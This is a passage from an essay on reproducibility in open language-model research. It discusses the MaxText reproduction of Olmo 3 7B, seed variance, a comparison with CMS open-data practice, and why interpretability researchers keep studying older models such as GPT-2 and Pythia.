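Repeating the training runs would be practical at the smaller sizes. *Olmicro* estimates that training takes 1.0, 2.8 and 8.8 days on one eight-GPU machine for the three smallest models, and 103 days for the largest. Nine extra runs of each of the three smallest would take about 113 days, little more than one run of the largest. The result would resemble PolyPythias, but with more capable models and a top size of 810 million parameters. Since the data and code are public, another laboratory could also do the extra runs.

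### Reproducing a published run

The first outside users of CMS collision data asked for worked examples that reproduce published results and for enough information to estimate errors. Ai2's Olmo 3, a larger family of models from 2025, now has a good worked example. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) used Ai2's published recipe to retrain the 7-billion-parameter model with Google's software and chips. The loss followed Ai2's published curve to the end of the 5.93-trillion-token run. The two models also matched on text that neither had seen in training.

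At one point, the Google version seemed to be outperforming the original. Tests on unseen text showed that a bug in the data-loading software had let the model memorise some of its training data. Without a published run to compare against, the team might have mistaken the low loss for success.

The match is strong evidence that the recipe is complete enough to follow, but weaker evidence about how much the results vary, because the team started from Ai2's own initial weights. A test with new random weights covered only 3.5% of the run and compared only the training loss. Ai2 staff were among the authors, so the project doesn't show whether outsiders could have done the same from the public files.

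Checked against the CMS recommendations, Olmo 3 does well except on error:

| Recommendation to CMS | Closest equivalent for Olmo 3 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep releasing research-grade data | Training data released along with the models | Yes |
| Keep one standard list of particles | Weights in a widely used format | Yes |
| Provide worked examples | Code, settings and a public log of the original run | Yes, for the first two training stages |
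| Provide information on detector response | Repeated runs that show how much results vary | Not for pretraining |
| Remove unusable data | Training text without the sequences that training skips | No, the code filters them out |
| Make the software faster to work with, and appoint a contact | Open training code and a contact address | Yes |

The fourth row affects the third. Amirkhanyan and colleagues show that two runs can match closely, but nobody knows how far apart two faithful runs of this recipe with different seeds would normally be. If the next team's model scores one point lower on some benchmark, the team will not be able to tell whether the difference comes from a mistake or from chance. Sellam and colleagues had the same difficulty with the original BERT.

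Ai2 has repeated parts of its training for another reason, to get a better model. *OLMo 2 32B* explains that for the earlier OLMo 2 7B, Ai2 ran the last stage of pretraining three times with the same 50 billion tokens in different orders, then averaged the three sets of weights. Comparing the three would show how much the order of that text matters. But they all continue from one checkpoint, so they share its errors, as Eisenstein's reward models did when only their fine-tuning seeds differed.

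### Do researchers stay with old models?

Clinical laboratories stayed with GRCh37 for years because their databases and old reports used its coordinates. Commercial users of language models have no comparable records that depend on an old model, and they often switch within months. Researchers who study how models work switch more slowly, because a newer model may lack the intermediate checkpoints, public data or earlier findings about it that they need, even if it is better at everything.

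Recent papers use both old and new models. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (June 2026) used only checkpoints from OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026) used both of those, plus Pythia and GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Lock-in seems weaker here than in clinical laboratories, because adding a model to a study usually means running the same code again. It comes mainly from researchers wanting to compare new results with old ones. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study of how models handle facts that conflict with their prompts. It kept GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B because the original had used them, and added the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

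Nobody seems to have counted which models interpretability and alignment papers study, so it is unclear how concentrated the field is on a few models. *Model Selection Guide*, a personal guide for newcomers, calls the GPT-2 family the most studied in interpretability but gives no figures. The concentration could sustain itself, since the guide recommends GPT-2 small to beginners partly because it already has so many tutorials, and to people who work on sparse autoencoders because trained ones are available for it.

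People who use these models defend them as cheap to run, well understood and comparable across papers. GPT-2 small needs about 1 gigabyte of memory and no graphics card, so people can afford to repeat experiments on it. But the cost advantage of old models has shrunk. The experiments in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* took about six hours on an Apple computer, mostly with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and Olmicro's smallest model has only about twice as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

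A well-understood model is most useful for testing a new method, because researchers can check the results against known answers. It is less useful for discovering how language models work in general, since much of what people know about GPT-2 small may be true only of that set of weights. Even a fair comparison of two methods on one model has limits, because both methods may fail on the next model.

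Comparing two different models may not show whether a result was peculiar to one training run. Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B differ in their seeds, their design, and the amount and content of their training data. If a result holds for both, it is probably fairly general. If a result from Pythia fails for Llama, researchers still don't know why, and they first need to rule out a quirk of the original run. For Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, they can do that by downloading the other nine runs, but they would have to train Pythia 6.9B again.
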